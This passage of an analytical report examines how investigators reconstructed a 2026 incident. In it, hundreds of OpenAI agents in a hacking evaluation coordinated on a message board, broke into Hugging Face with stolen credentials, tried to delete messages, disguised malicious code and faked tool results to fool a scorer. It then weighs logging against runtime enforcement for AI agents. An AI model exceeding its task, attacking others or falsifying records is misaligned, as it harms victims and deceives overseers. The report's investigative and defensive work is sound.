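| 11–13 July | Agents share Hugging Face's production credentials and break in | Hugging Face detects an intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | A second alert leads to ExploitGym | OpenAI begins to stop the runs but sees no link to Hugging Face |
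| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies make the connection |

The connection came 69 days after the first known post and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders who could have changed the company's response apparently did not, even in early July. An investigator should therefore record who had seen which entries by each date and what they concluded from them. This requires alert tickets, staff messages and notes of decisions as well as the server's logs.

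She should also judge each decision by what the person who made it could have seen at the time. Agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan a network, and on 27 June nobody could have known about an attack that began two weeks later. But the responders had already found that agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, so hindsight explains only part of the difference. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

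The first event in such a timeline is the earliest that anyone has found. OpenAI's narrative begins with a file that an agent wrote to the server on 8 May, but its table of events lists an earlier one from 20 April.

### Preserving records before repairing the system

On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a fresh server into use the next day. That is roughly the right order, but OpenAI told Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt that the switch had erased every message on the earlier message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Perhaps the preserved storage did not include the part of the server that held those messages. Neither report reconciles the two statements.

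The loss left a gap in the records just before the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. For that period, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps. The old messages might have helped to show what the agents that started the July board had already learned from one another, because OpenAI had trained those agents while the earlier board was in use.

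OpenAI copied the July board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had administrator rights over the computers that ran the server, so they might have been able to change old messages. The investigators found several attempts to delete or edit messages, but none that succeeded. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but could not rule it out, especially because they had no transcripts from the final days. Regular copies to a machine that the agents couldn't reach would have made it much easier to check whether messages had been changed.

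An investigator who finds a compromised server should first cut off the agents' access, then copy everything on the server, including caches and temporary files, before engineers rebuild it. She should also ask outside services to preserve what the agents left there. OpenAI's agents had stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI saved these files before removing public access to them, and they contained the credentials that led to Hugging Face.

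### Connecting the records of two companies

Three identifiers appeared in both companies' investigations. Each could have had another explanation if it had been the only match.

| Identifier | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Among the files saved from Organization 1 | Already replaced in response to the intrusion | Two separate intruders had obtained the same credentials |
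| Server hostname | The name of OpenAI's package server | Found during its investigation | OpenAI was a customer and may have connected for ordinary reasons |
| Storage account | Used by the agents at Organization 1 | Found during its investigation | The account's login details were public, so others could have used it |

The hostname strengthens the case most, because a second intruder with the same public credentials would not normally connect through OpenAI's server. An innocent connection by OpenAI would not explain the stolen credentials or the storage account. OpenAI therefore treated the credentials as evidence of a possible link, and the other two matches as further support for it.

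The discovery was partly luck. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials replaced. It then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, according to Willison's account of a video OpenAI released.

The companies could probably have found the link on 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch. Agents had posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board on 11 July, but OpenAI was asking about its own data and had no reason to search the board for them. A victim could make such searches easier by sending its customers and suppliers fingerprints of the stolen credentials, which would let them check their own systems without learning the credentials. This is safe for long random keys but not for short passwords.

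### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. Their main sources were the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning text. The copy of the board had some 1.2 million relevant entries, because agents split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

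Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Around 95% of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This precaution was sensible, but it prevented comparison runs that could have shown which instructions or messages caused an agent to join.

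### Estimating what the collection lacks

At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for keywords tied to known steps of the intrusion, such as the name of Hugging Face's website or the flaws the agents exploited. Such a search finds agents that did what the searcher already knows about. It can miss agents that planned the work, supplied tools or gave advice without using those keywords.

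To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. The messages served as a second list, as procurement records do when they are used to check a public register. Of the first 100 messages sampled, 15 concerned the attack, and the collection included the writers of only three of those. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample.

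| Transcripts | Messages in the test | Traced | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, initial search | 15 about the attack | 20% | 7–45% |
| First set, more thorough search | The same 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
| First set, larger sample | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20–30% |
| Final set, traced to the exact action | 100 of all kinds | 93% | 86–97% |
| Final set, traced at least to an agent | The same 100 | 99% | 95–100% |

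The ranges, calculated here with the Wilson formula, account only for chance in drawing the sample, not for a poor search, which can matter just as much. The second row has twice the rate of the first, although the messages and transcripts were the same. OpenAI estimated the true share for the first set at roughly 30%, because its search for the larger sample had also missed some writers.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched all ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the address of the message board. This simpler search found 1,196 transcripts, many of them new. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the action that wrote them and six to a likely agent, but could not trace the last one. Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so they probably counted one message twice. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity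 on the board, which is a slightly stronger conclusion than a sample of 100 can justify.

The larger collection also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. They did not discover until the third visit that some transcripts contained false tool results.

The 99% applies only to agents that wrote on this board. The sample came from the board, and OpenAI had selected the transcripts by the board's address, so both the sample and the transcripts would miss an agent that joined the attack without using the board. Agents also exchanged files and messages elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the package server. The investigators had a similar impression but did not examine the estimate carefully.

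Some of the agents' transcripts were incomplete. Occasionally an agent's environment reverted to an earlier state, which erased the intervening period from the agent's memory and its transcript but left the messages on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from such a period, both from the same agent, which later found messages it didn't remember sending. Other transcripts ended too early, in one case about three and a half hours before the agent's script posted its last message.

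The investigators estimate that resets destroyed the records of 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%, which they considered too high. OpenAI removed their reasons for lowering it from the published report to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders cannot check the correction. The investigators think they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, after allowing for both resets and early endings.

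### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. Without them, the investigators could not tell whether an agent had copied an idea from another agent or had the idea first.

They looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If the agent saw time t₁ at step a and time t₂ at step b, the estimate for a step k between them is

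t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − a) / (b − a).

Suppose an agent saw the time as 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260. Spacing the steps evenly puts step 220 at 14:10. But if one of the first 20 steps was a download that took 20 minutes, and the other 59 steps shared the remaining 10 minutes evenly, the agent reached step 220 at about 14:23.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The tests somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimates are easiest. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

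These timestamp errors hardly affect an hourly chart of activity, but they can reverse the order of two closely spaced actions. In one case, at least three agents appeared to have used a technique before the agent that made it popular, but the investigators could not rule out that these agents' timestamps were wrong.

In OpenAI's table of events, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, while the investigators put it at around 16:00. The two accounts may not be independent on this point, because the investigators relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

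### Testing whether the entries are true

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a tool result that the recorded command had not produced. The agents had falsified these results to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer.

All the falsified results that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They looked for more ambitious cases and found none, and they would have expected to see intermediate attempts if agents had gone much further. That argument is reasonable, but successful falsification would leave little to find, so they could not exclude subtler cases. They also expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%, because their search missed at least one agent known to have falsified a result.

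OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified transcripts unless the graders and monitors use some other record. If they do, that record would have been the best one to compare with the transcripts. Without it, the package server's record of requests could serve as an independent check.

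Still, most of the investigators' conclusions do not depend on any single tool result. Their count of the agents on the board, for instance, is based on many messages and transcripts that agree with one another.

### Reading with AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

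The investigators ran twelve searches over the full collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages or trying to alert a human. For every section of a transcript, an AI model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote reports on them. The investigators checked what they could of these reports, which came to well over a thousand pages.

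The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have. A second reading by another developer's model would have been useful, at least for a sample, but OpenAI would have had to let that model see its unpublished data.

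The wording of the question can change a result as much as the model's errors can. The published search found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. A reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know which criteria the search used.

Searches of small samples are a poor guide to rare behaviour. During the first visit, the investigators ran some searches on only 10 to 30 transcripts. If a search of n random transcripts finds no case, the true rate could still be as high as about

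3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. For 30 transcripts that is 10%, or as many as 130 in a collection of 1,300. This assumes that the reader recognises every case it sees, which these AI analysts did not.

People should therefore also read some of the transcripts in which the AI found nothing. Suppose they read 50 of the 1,204 transcripts without a detected falsification and found false results in two. They would then estimate that about 48 of the 1,204 contain false results, which would raise the total from 96 to 144, or 11% of the whole collection. An estimate based on two cases would be rough, but it would give readers some idea of how much the AI had missed.

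### Who set the questions

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation would cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the adequacy of its response or attacks on unrelated targets. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

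OpenAI could also remove any information that was not yet public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI suggested changes to emphasis and tone as well, and the investigators made edits in response.

One can fairly object that a company under investigation should not have this much control. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that they did not want to discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text. They still stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they state that the report notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions.

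The investigators' conduct supports their account to some extent. They reported that the first collection was too small, and OpenAI responded by providing about four times as many transcripts. The published findings are also unflattering to OpenAI. But the reliability of a statement about what a company removed depends on how much of its records the investigators could see, and they could see only what OpenAI gave them. Their report is strong evidence on the questions they examined, but it cannot support a verdict on the company's conduct.

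### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, also investigated it. It first noticed the intrusion when an AI-assisted system connected several security signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. At that stage it attributed the attack to an "autonomous AI agent system", Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July.

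Hugging Face later published a more detailed timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* as covering about 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 groups, from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from logs that the attackers left on an outside code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of the actions (44%) took place on 11 July. The 3,779 actions on 9 July were mostly preparations the agents made before entering Hugging Face's systems.

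| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Attackers' logs on an outside sandbox | Server records, model runs and recovered files | Message board and transcripts |
| Period | 9–13 July | 20 April–20 July | Mainly 7–13 July |
| Extent | About 17,600 actions | Commands run on 41 Hugging Face servers | Over 70,000 messages and files; about 700 attackers |
| Apparent motive | Stealing the test's solutions | Finding or stealing solutions | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |

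The counts measure different things, so a larger count does not indicate a more complete investigation. The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover. From its logs, the attack looked like the work of one agent system, and only the message board and transcripts showed that hundreds of agents had divided the work among themselves.

The disagreement about motive also comes from the records. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's belief that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions. That was a sensible inference from what the agents searched for and downloaded. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning. They had an AI analyst examine 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged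 the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

Hugging Face was therefore probably right about one motive but wrong to treat it as the only one. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they found that the two motives often overlapped. Because a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what drives it, the ranking of the two motives is less certain than the finding that both were common.

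Two careful accounts can disagree on even simple facts. Both OpenAI and the investigators describe an agent that found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July and posted them on the board, but OpenAI counts 14 credentials and the investigators count two. They may have used different definitions, or an AI analyst may have misread the transcript. Anyone combining the accounts should keep both numbers, with their sources, until they can check the original message.

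### Searching old logs again

Once investigators know what an incident looks like, they can search for earlier examples. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs and found that agents had occasionally used improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one training run, the overall rate of such communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, became much more common. A count of all cases would not have shown this increase.

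Other discoveries also came late. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the results of its own retrospective review. In Australia, an AI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, but notification came on 10 September, 84 days later. A 30-day log would have expired long before then.

A retrospective search is also limited by what the people running it know at the time. The keywords for the first 285 transcripts described the intrusion, and the investigators got a much fuller picture once OpenAI searched for the message board instead. A company should therefore keep the exact wording of each search, the model that carried it out, and the number and dates of the runs it covered. When someone discovers a new warning sign, the company can repeat the search and see which earlier assurances no longer hold.

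## Whether records of permissions and state changes can replace runtime enforcement

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left enough records for investigators to reconstruct most of what they did, but nobody used those records in time to stop them. Some security researchers still argue that good records can achieve much of what preventive controls do. Under this approach, the invoice company could let its gateway pass every payment, then use the logs and the bank statement to find the payments that broke a rule.

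### The case for relying on records

A company that records every permission and state change, and ties each to a person, can find violations, reverse them and punish whoever was responsible. Staff who expect this will mostly follow the rules, so the company needs fewer checks in advance.

Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, points out that locks on houses and shops keep out casual intruders, but burglars stay away mainly because the expected punishment, its severity multiplied by the chance of getting caught, outweighs what they could steal. Lampson (2013), in *Retroactive Security*, calls computer access control a failure and argues that the financial system is secure mainly because people can undo almost any transaction.

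Preventive controls also stop legitimate work. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes an employee with a deadline who arrives early, finds that someone has changed the printer settings, and can't reach an administrator. A strict system would prevent the employee from fixing the settings. Povey proposes an "optimistic" system that blocks plainly dangerous actions but permits questionable ones, logs them, and lets an administrator reverse them later. If a supplier threatened on a Friday evening to cut off the company's heating oil, an optimistic gateway would allow the €7,400 payment and Keller would review it on Monday.

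Strict controls can even make the records worse. Schneier's *Laissez-Faire Access Control* discusses a paper on file sharing, which argues that people who can't share files through the official system find other ways, usually with less protection and poorer audit trails. If the gateway refused too many payments, Weber might start making them by hand on the bank's website.

Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues (2008), in *Information accountability*, make a similar case for privacy, arguing that access control and encryption can no longer protect it, so laws and systems should hold people accountable for misusing personal information. Slides from MIT CSAIL summarise the aim as being able to determine what happened to information after its use and identify inappropriate uses. Udell (2002), in *ACLs don't scale, accountability does*, endorses the practical argument that accountability relies on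 processing logs, which gets cheaper as storage does, and that the costly analysis can wait until someone needs it.

Povey and Lampson would both keep some access control. Povey keeps a list of forbidden actions, and Lampson wants coarser rules that are easier to get right. The strongest version of the argument therefore combines a few firm prohibitions with good records of everything else.

### What detection, reversal and punishment require

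Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, considered whether reliably recording break-ins could replace preventing them, an idea they called *compromise recording*. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers out only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. They doubted that this would work for computers, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can remove the traces. Tamper-evident logs have since solved part of this problem by making changes to the records detectable, though they protect only what someone recorded.

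Whether the company can reverse a violation depends on the action. An accountant can correct a wrong entry with another entry. The company may need to go to court to recover €7,400 from a dishonest supplier, and the money may be gone. If the agent emails a confidential contract to a competitor, nothing can make the competitor forget it. Lampson accepts that undoing damage doesn't help with secrecy. Povey requires every optimistic action to have a *compensating transaction*, an operation that returns the data to a valid state, but says it is unclear what that operation would be for messages sent over a network.

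Povey also makes an exception for accounting and financial systems, which covers the invoice agent. He recommends strict controls for these systems because the risk of fraud outweighs the benefits of flexibility. This seems to contradict Lampson's view that finance is secure because transactions are reversible, but the two are probably thinking of different situations. Reversal works well between regulated banks that know their customers, but much less well once a thief has withdrawn the money.

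Reversing a change may not undo what happened while it was in effect. In one of Povey's examples, a user loosens the permissions on an important file. An administrator can restore them, but can never be sure what the user did in the meantime. Likewise, if someone raised the invoice agent's limit to €10,000 for two days, restoring the old limit would not recover the payments made under the new one.

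Punishment is the weakest part of the argument when the actor is an AI agent, which has no salary to lose and cannot go to prison. A court can punish the company, its staff or the agent's vendor. But a company that expects a fine for its agent's mistakes has a good reason to install a control that blocks them, so deterrence may lead to enforcement instead of replacing it. Courts may also be unable to reach whoever planted the false instruction in the supplier's email. Lampson makes a similar point about national security, where no police or courts can punish attackers and preventing mistakes matters more.

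Povey's scheme assumes that users are generally trustworthy, that they seldom need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage. A clerk who has behaved well for years will probably behave well tomorrow, but the invoice agent may handle a hundred emails correctly and then follow a stranger's instruction in the next one.

### What a reference monitor must do

The classic alternative to relying on records comes from James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, which set out the *reference monitor*. This component stands between users or programs and whatever they want to use, and decides on each request. Anderson required three things of its implementation:

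1. It must check every access. If the invoice agent can pay through the gateway or with a saved bank key, the gateway is not a reference monitor for payments.
2. Nobody it controls may be able to tamper with it. The agent must not be able to edit the gateway's program or the file containing the €5,000 rule.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement is needed because normal use doesn't reveal security faults. Ordinary users don't try improper access paths, so they never discover that one is open. Someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if it is small. *Principles*, a set of lecture slides by Levchenko (2017), reproduces the page on which Saltzer and Schroeder explain this.

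Even a small mechanism needs testing. Jing built a gate for AI agents that has 17 rules and 1,635 lines of code. Tests with simulated attacks found four faults that design reviews had missed. One made the gate too strict, so it did not show up in the overall figures.

A written instruction to the model is not a reference monitor. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then asked them to decide on 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated "please execute this" as approval. Even at the setting meant to minimise random variation, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. Pirch and colleagues found that the agents they studied often keep security guidance in text files that the model reads. Later text can override this guidance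 because only the model applies it.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. Fred Schneider worked out the limit in 2000 for a monitor that sees each action before it takes effect and can only halt the run. Such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule P is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is a finite beginning α of σ such that

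every continuation of α also breaks P.

"No payment above €5,000 without prior approval" is a safety property because once an unapproved payment of €7,400 is made, no later event can make the run comply. A monitor can enforce this rule by halting the run just before the payment. "Every valid invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because an agent that has not yet paid an invoice could still pay it tomorrow. There is therefore never conclusive evidence of a violation for the monitor to act on, and halting the agent would only ensure that the invoice stayed unpaid.

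A rule can be a safety property and still be unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. Suppose an agent must pay each invoice by its due date. If an invoice is still unpaid, the violation occurs at a definite moment, midnight on that date, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. In general, a monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce a rule if an event outside its control can turn a compliant run into a violation.

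| Rule | When a violation shows | Can a monitor that only blocks enforce it? | What a complete log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment above €5,000 without prior approval | At the payment | Yes | A payment with no earlier approval |
| Pay every invoice by its due date | When the date passes | No | A late or missing payment |
| Pay every valid invoice eventually | At no definite time | No | Only that an invoice is still unpaid |
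| Payment dates must not depend on the secret cash balance | In no single run | Not by watching one run | A pattern across many comparable runs |

For two of the rules in the table, a log can reveal a violation that this kind of monitor could not have stopped. That is a good reason to keep records in addition to enforcement, but not to replace enforcement with them.

In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors, which can also suppress or insert actions. If every order an agent places must eventually be followed by a payment, such a monitor could hold each order until the agent is ready to pay and then release both. This works only if the agent can continue without the supplier's reply. Tallam proposes a similar range of responses for AI agents. Besides allowing or denying an action, a control could pause it, defer it, roll it back, change its arguments,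 refer it to a person, or reduce the agent's permissions.

An editing monitor could also pay an invoice itself shortly before the due date. But if the invoice is for €7,400 and Keller hasn't approved it, either paying or waiting breaks a rule. The company has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

### Two payments and one balance check

A rule that is enforceable in theory may still fail because of how the company checks it. Suppose the account holds €6,000 and must not go below zero. The agent requests payments of €4,000 and €3,500 almost simultaneously.

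| Step | Payment A: €4,000 | Payment B: €3,500 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway reads the balance | | €6,000 |
| 2 | | Gateway reads the balance | €6,000 |
| 3 | Gateway allows and deducts it | | €2,000 |
| 4 | | Gateway allows and deducts it | −€1,500 |

This is a *check-then-act race*, in which the situation changes between a check and the action that relies on it. The log would contain two accurate entries, each showing a balance of €6,000 and a decision to allow the payment. An auditor could find the overdraft afterwards by adding up the payments.

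The remedy is to combine the check and the deduction in one indivisible step that deducts the amount only if the balance still covers it. Payment B would then fail because only €2,000 would be left. The gateway can do this reliably only if every payment goes through it. If Weber also pays suppliers on the bank's website, only the bank can do both in one step.

Povey's prototype deals with such races by rechecking some files after a program has opened them and killing the program if the file has changed. That may be soon enough for a file, but a second check on a payment may come after the money has gone.

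An approval can go out of date in the same way. Jing's first version checked only the description of the agent's intended action, so an attacker could get a file approved, replace its contents and run it. The gate now stores a fingerprint of the file at approval and computes it again before execution. Another version let agents use an approval twice, and the blocking rate in the relevant test was only 77.8%. It rose to 100% when approvals became single-use. If Keller approves a payment, her approval should therefore cover the exact amount and account number, and the payment service should cancel the approval as soon as the agent uses it.

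### Three permitted payments

Suppose the agent also needs approval to spend more than €10,000 a day. It makes three payments of €4,000 in one day. Each is below the €5,000 limit, but together they come to €12,000.

Many policy engines, the programs that decide whether to allow a request, would miss this. Tallam explains that they are *stateless*, meaning that they decide on each request without remembering earlier ones. To enforce the daily limit, the gateway must keep a running total T and allow a payment of x only if

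T + x ≤ 10,000.

The total would be €4,000 after the first payment and €8,000 after the second, and the gateway would refuse the third. But if the gateway reads a total of €4,000 for both the second and third requests, each would seem to bring the total to €8,000, and the gateway would allow both. To prevent this race, the gateway must also check and update the total in one step.

All the gateways must also share that total. A company with three agents behind three separate gateways, each with its own count, could spend €30,000 in a day without any gateway detecting a breach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls such limits *aggregation bounds*. It reviews 89 primary sources and identifies these bounds, and runtime enforcement in general, as the main unresolved gaps.

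Some rules are harder to enforce than limits on sums of money. Tallam gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and may send messages outside the company, but should not send such messages after reading those documents. The gateway has to keep a record of what the agent has read, and it can't easily detect whether a later message contains anything confidential. The simplest safe rule is to block all outside messages for the rest of the session, but this would also stop the invoice agent from sending a supplier a harmless reply.

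### A permission that outlives its withdrawal

At minute 0, the invoice agent receives an access token, a digital pass that the payment service accepts for 60 minutes. At minute 5, Keller notices the planted email and withdraws the agent's permission in the company's permission register. The payment service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, not the register, so it still accepts a payment from the agent at minute 40.

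Both records are accurate. The register shows that the permission ended at minute 5, and the payment log shows a valid token at minute 40. Together they prove that the payment came 35 minutes after the permission ended, but Keller's entry in the register could not stop the payment. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this problem in their principle of complete mediation. They advised scepticism about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone must update that result whenever the permission changes.

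Tokens that expire sooner reduce the delay between withdrawing a permission and ending access. If a withdrawal is equally likely at any point in a token's life, a 60-minute token remains usable for an average of 30 minutes afterwards, and a five-minute token for two and a half. The agent would have to renew the five-minute token twelve times as often.

The payment service could instead check the register before every payment. This almost removes the delay, but if the register fails, the service must either refuse all payments or accept some that it can't check. Keller might also withdraw the permission in the short gap between the check and the payment.

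### Databases that reject invalid changes

A record can enforce a rule when the rule is about the record itself. A bank can program its ledger to reject any transfer that would take an account below zero. The money in the account is an entry in that ledger, so rejecting the transfer prevents the payment.

Povey summarises a long-standing model from commercial computing, by David Clark and David Wilson, in which users may change protected data only through certified procedures that take it from one valid state to another. The model doesn't protect data that a user types in until one of these procedures accepts it. A database can require a delivery-note number before it marks an invoice for furniture as payable, but it can't check that the furniture arrived.

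The company's own accounts can't stop a payment the way the bank's ledger can. If the bank has already paid €7,400 and the company's accounting database rejects the entry, the money is still gone and the accounts are now wrong.

A blockchain can enforce rules over its own state much as the bank's ledger does. If the company held digital money there, it could put that money under a *smart contract*, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract could block any transfer above a set amount without Keller's digital signature. The agent could not move that money any other way unless it obtained her signing key or found a fault in the contract.

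### Agent registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, applies this technology to registers of AI agents. It defines three registries, and each rejects some changes to its own entries but accepts claims about the outside world that it cannot check.

| Registry | Contents | A change it rejects | A claim it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
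| Identity | A number for each agent and a link to a file describing it | A new link from someone without the owner's authority | That the agent works as the file describes |
| Reputation | Feedback from clients | Feedback from the account that owns the agent | That the feedback comes from a genuine, independent client |
| Validation | Requests for checks, and their results | A result from anyone but the validator named in the request | That the validator did the check properly |

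The reputation registry stops an owner from praising its agent from its own account, but the owner can open another account and praise it from there. The proposal acknowledges that fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation, and states that the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

If the invoice company registered its agent with the description "human approval above €5,000", the blockchain would preserve that statement and show who made it, but it would not stop an unapproved bank transfer of €7,400. A supplier could program its own system to deal only with registered agents that have good feedback, but then the supplier's system would be enforcing the rule. As with the permission register, an entry affects an action only if the service that carries out the action checks it.

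### What authorisation systems blocked and missed

Researchers have begun to measure how well enforcement works for AI agents. Jing's test had 313 cases, including ordinary tasks, openly dangerous operations, disguised ones, altered or reused approvals, and deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. When agents could act directly, 98.3% of attacks took effect. With the complete enforcement system in place, 7.7% did.

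Much of the improvement came from the *sandbox*, an operating-system control, separate from the gate, that restricts what a program can reach. Without it, 30.8% of attacks still succeeded. The gate checks what an action appears to be, so an attacker can get past it by disguising the action, but the sandbox still limits what that action can do.

The system also refused 6 of the 54 harmless tasks in the test, or 11.1%. With so few cases, the true rate for similar tasks could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. At 11.1%, the system would wrongly refuse four or five of the invoice agent's 41 monthly payments. When Jing instead relied on instructions to Claude Opus 5, the model failed to carry out only one of 30 harmless tasks but permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in attacks permitted is very large.

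| System | Delay | Harmless actions refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | 0.16 or 0.68 seconds to search a log of 50,000 lines, depending on the query | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| Nian and colleagues | 8.3 milliseconds per call (median) | 1.2% | None of 48 |
| Tallam | Under 10 microseconds per decision | No live test | No live test |

These results don't show which system is best, because the researchers chose different attacks and measured different kinds of delay. Tallam timed only the core program that makes the decision, without a working agent. Jing's figure for the complete system relies partly on a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall success rate was almost the same, at 7.6%, but many individual results differed. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than a prediction about any one attack.

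The agents that people use may have weaker controls. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar ones. All four ran their file access controls at the same privilege level as their message processing, so an attacker who took over the message processing could also bypass the file controls. All four also gave the model trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same text. Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, though some useful abilities of such agents are insecure by design.

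### When an action bypasses the checkpoint

No test of a gate measures what happens to requests that never reach it. When the invoice agent pays with a saved bank key, for example, the gateway has nothing to refuse. Suppose a share *u* of attacks takes such a route and the gate misses a share *m* of the rest. The share that succeeds is then

u + (1 − u) × m.

If one attack in ten bypasses the gate, then with Jing's miss rate of 7.7% the total miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.077, or about 17%. Improving the gate could not bring that total below 10%.

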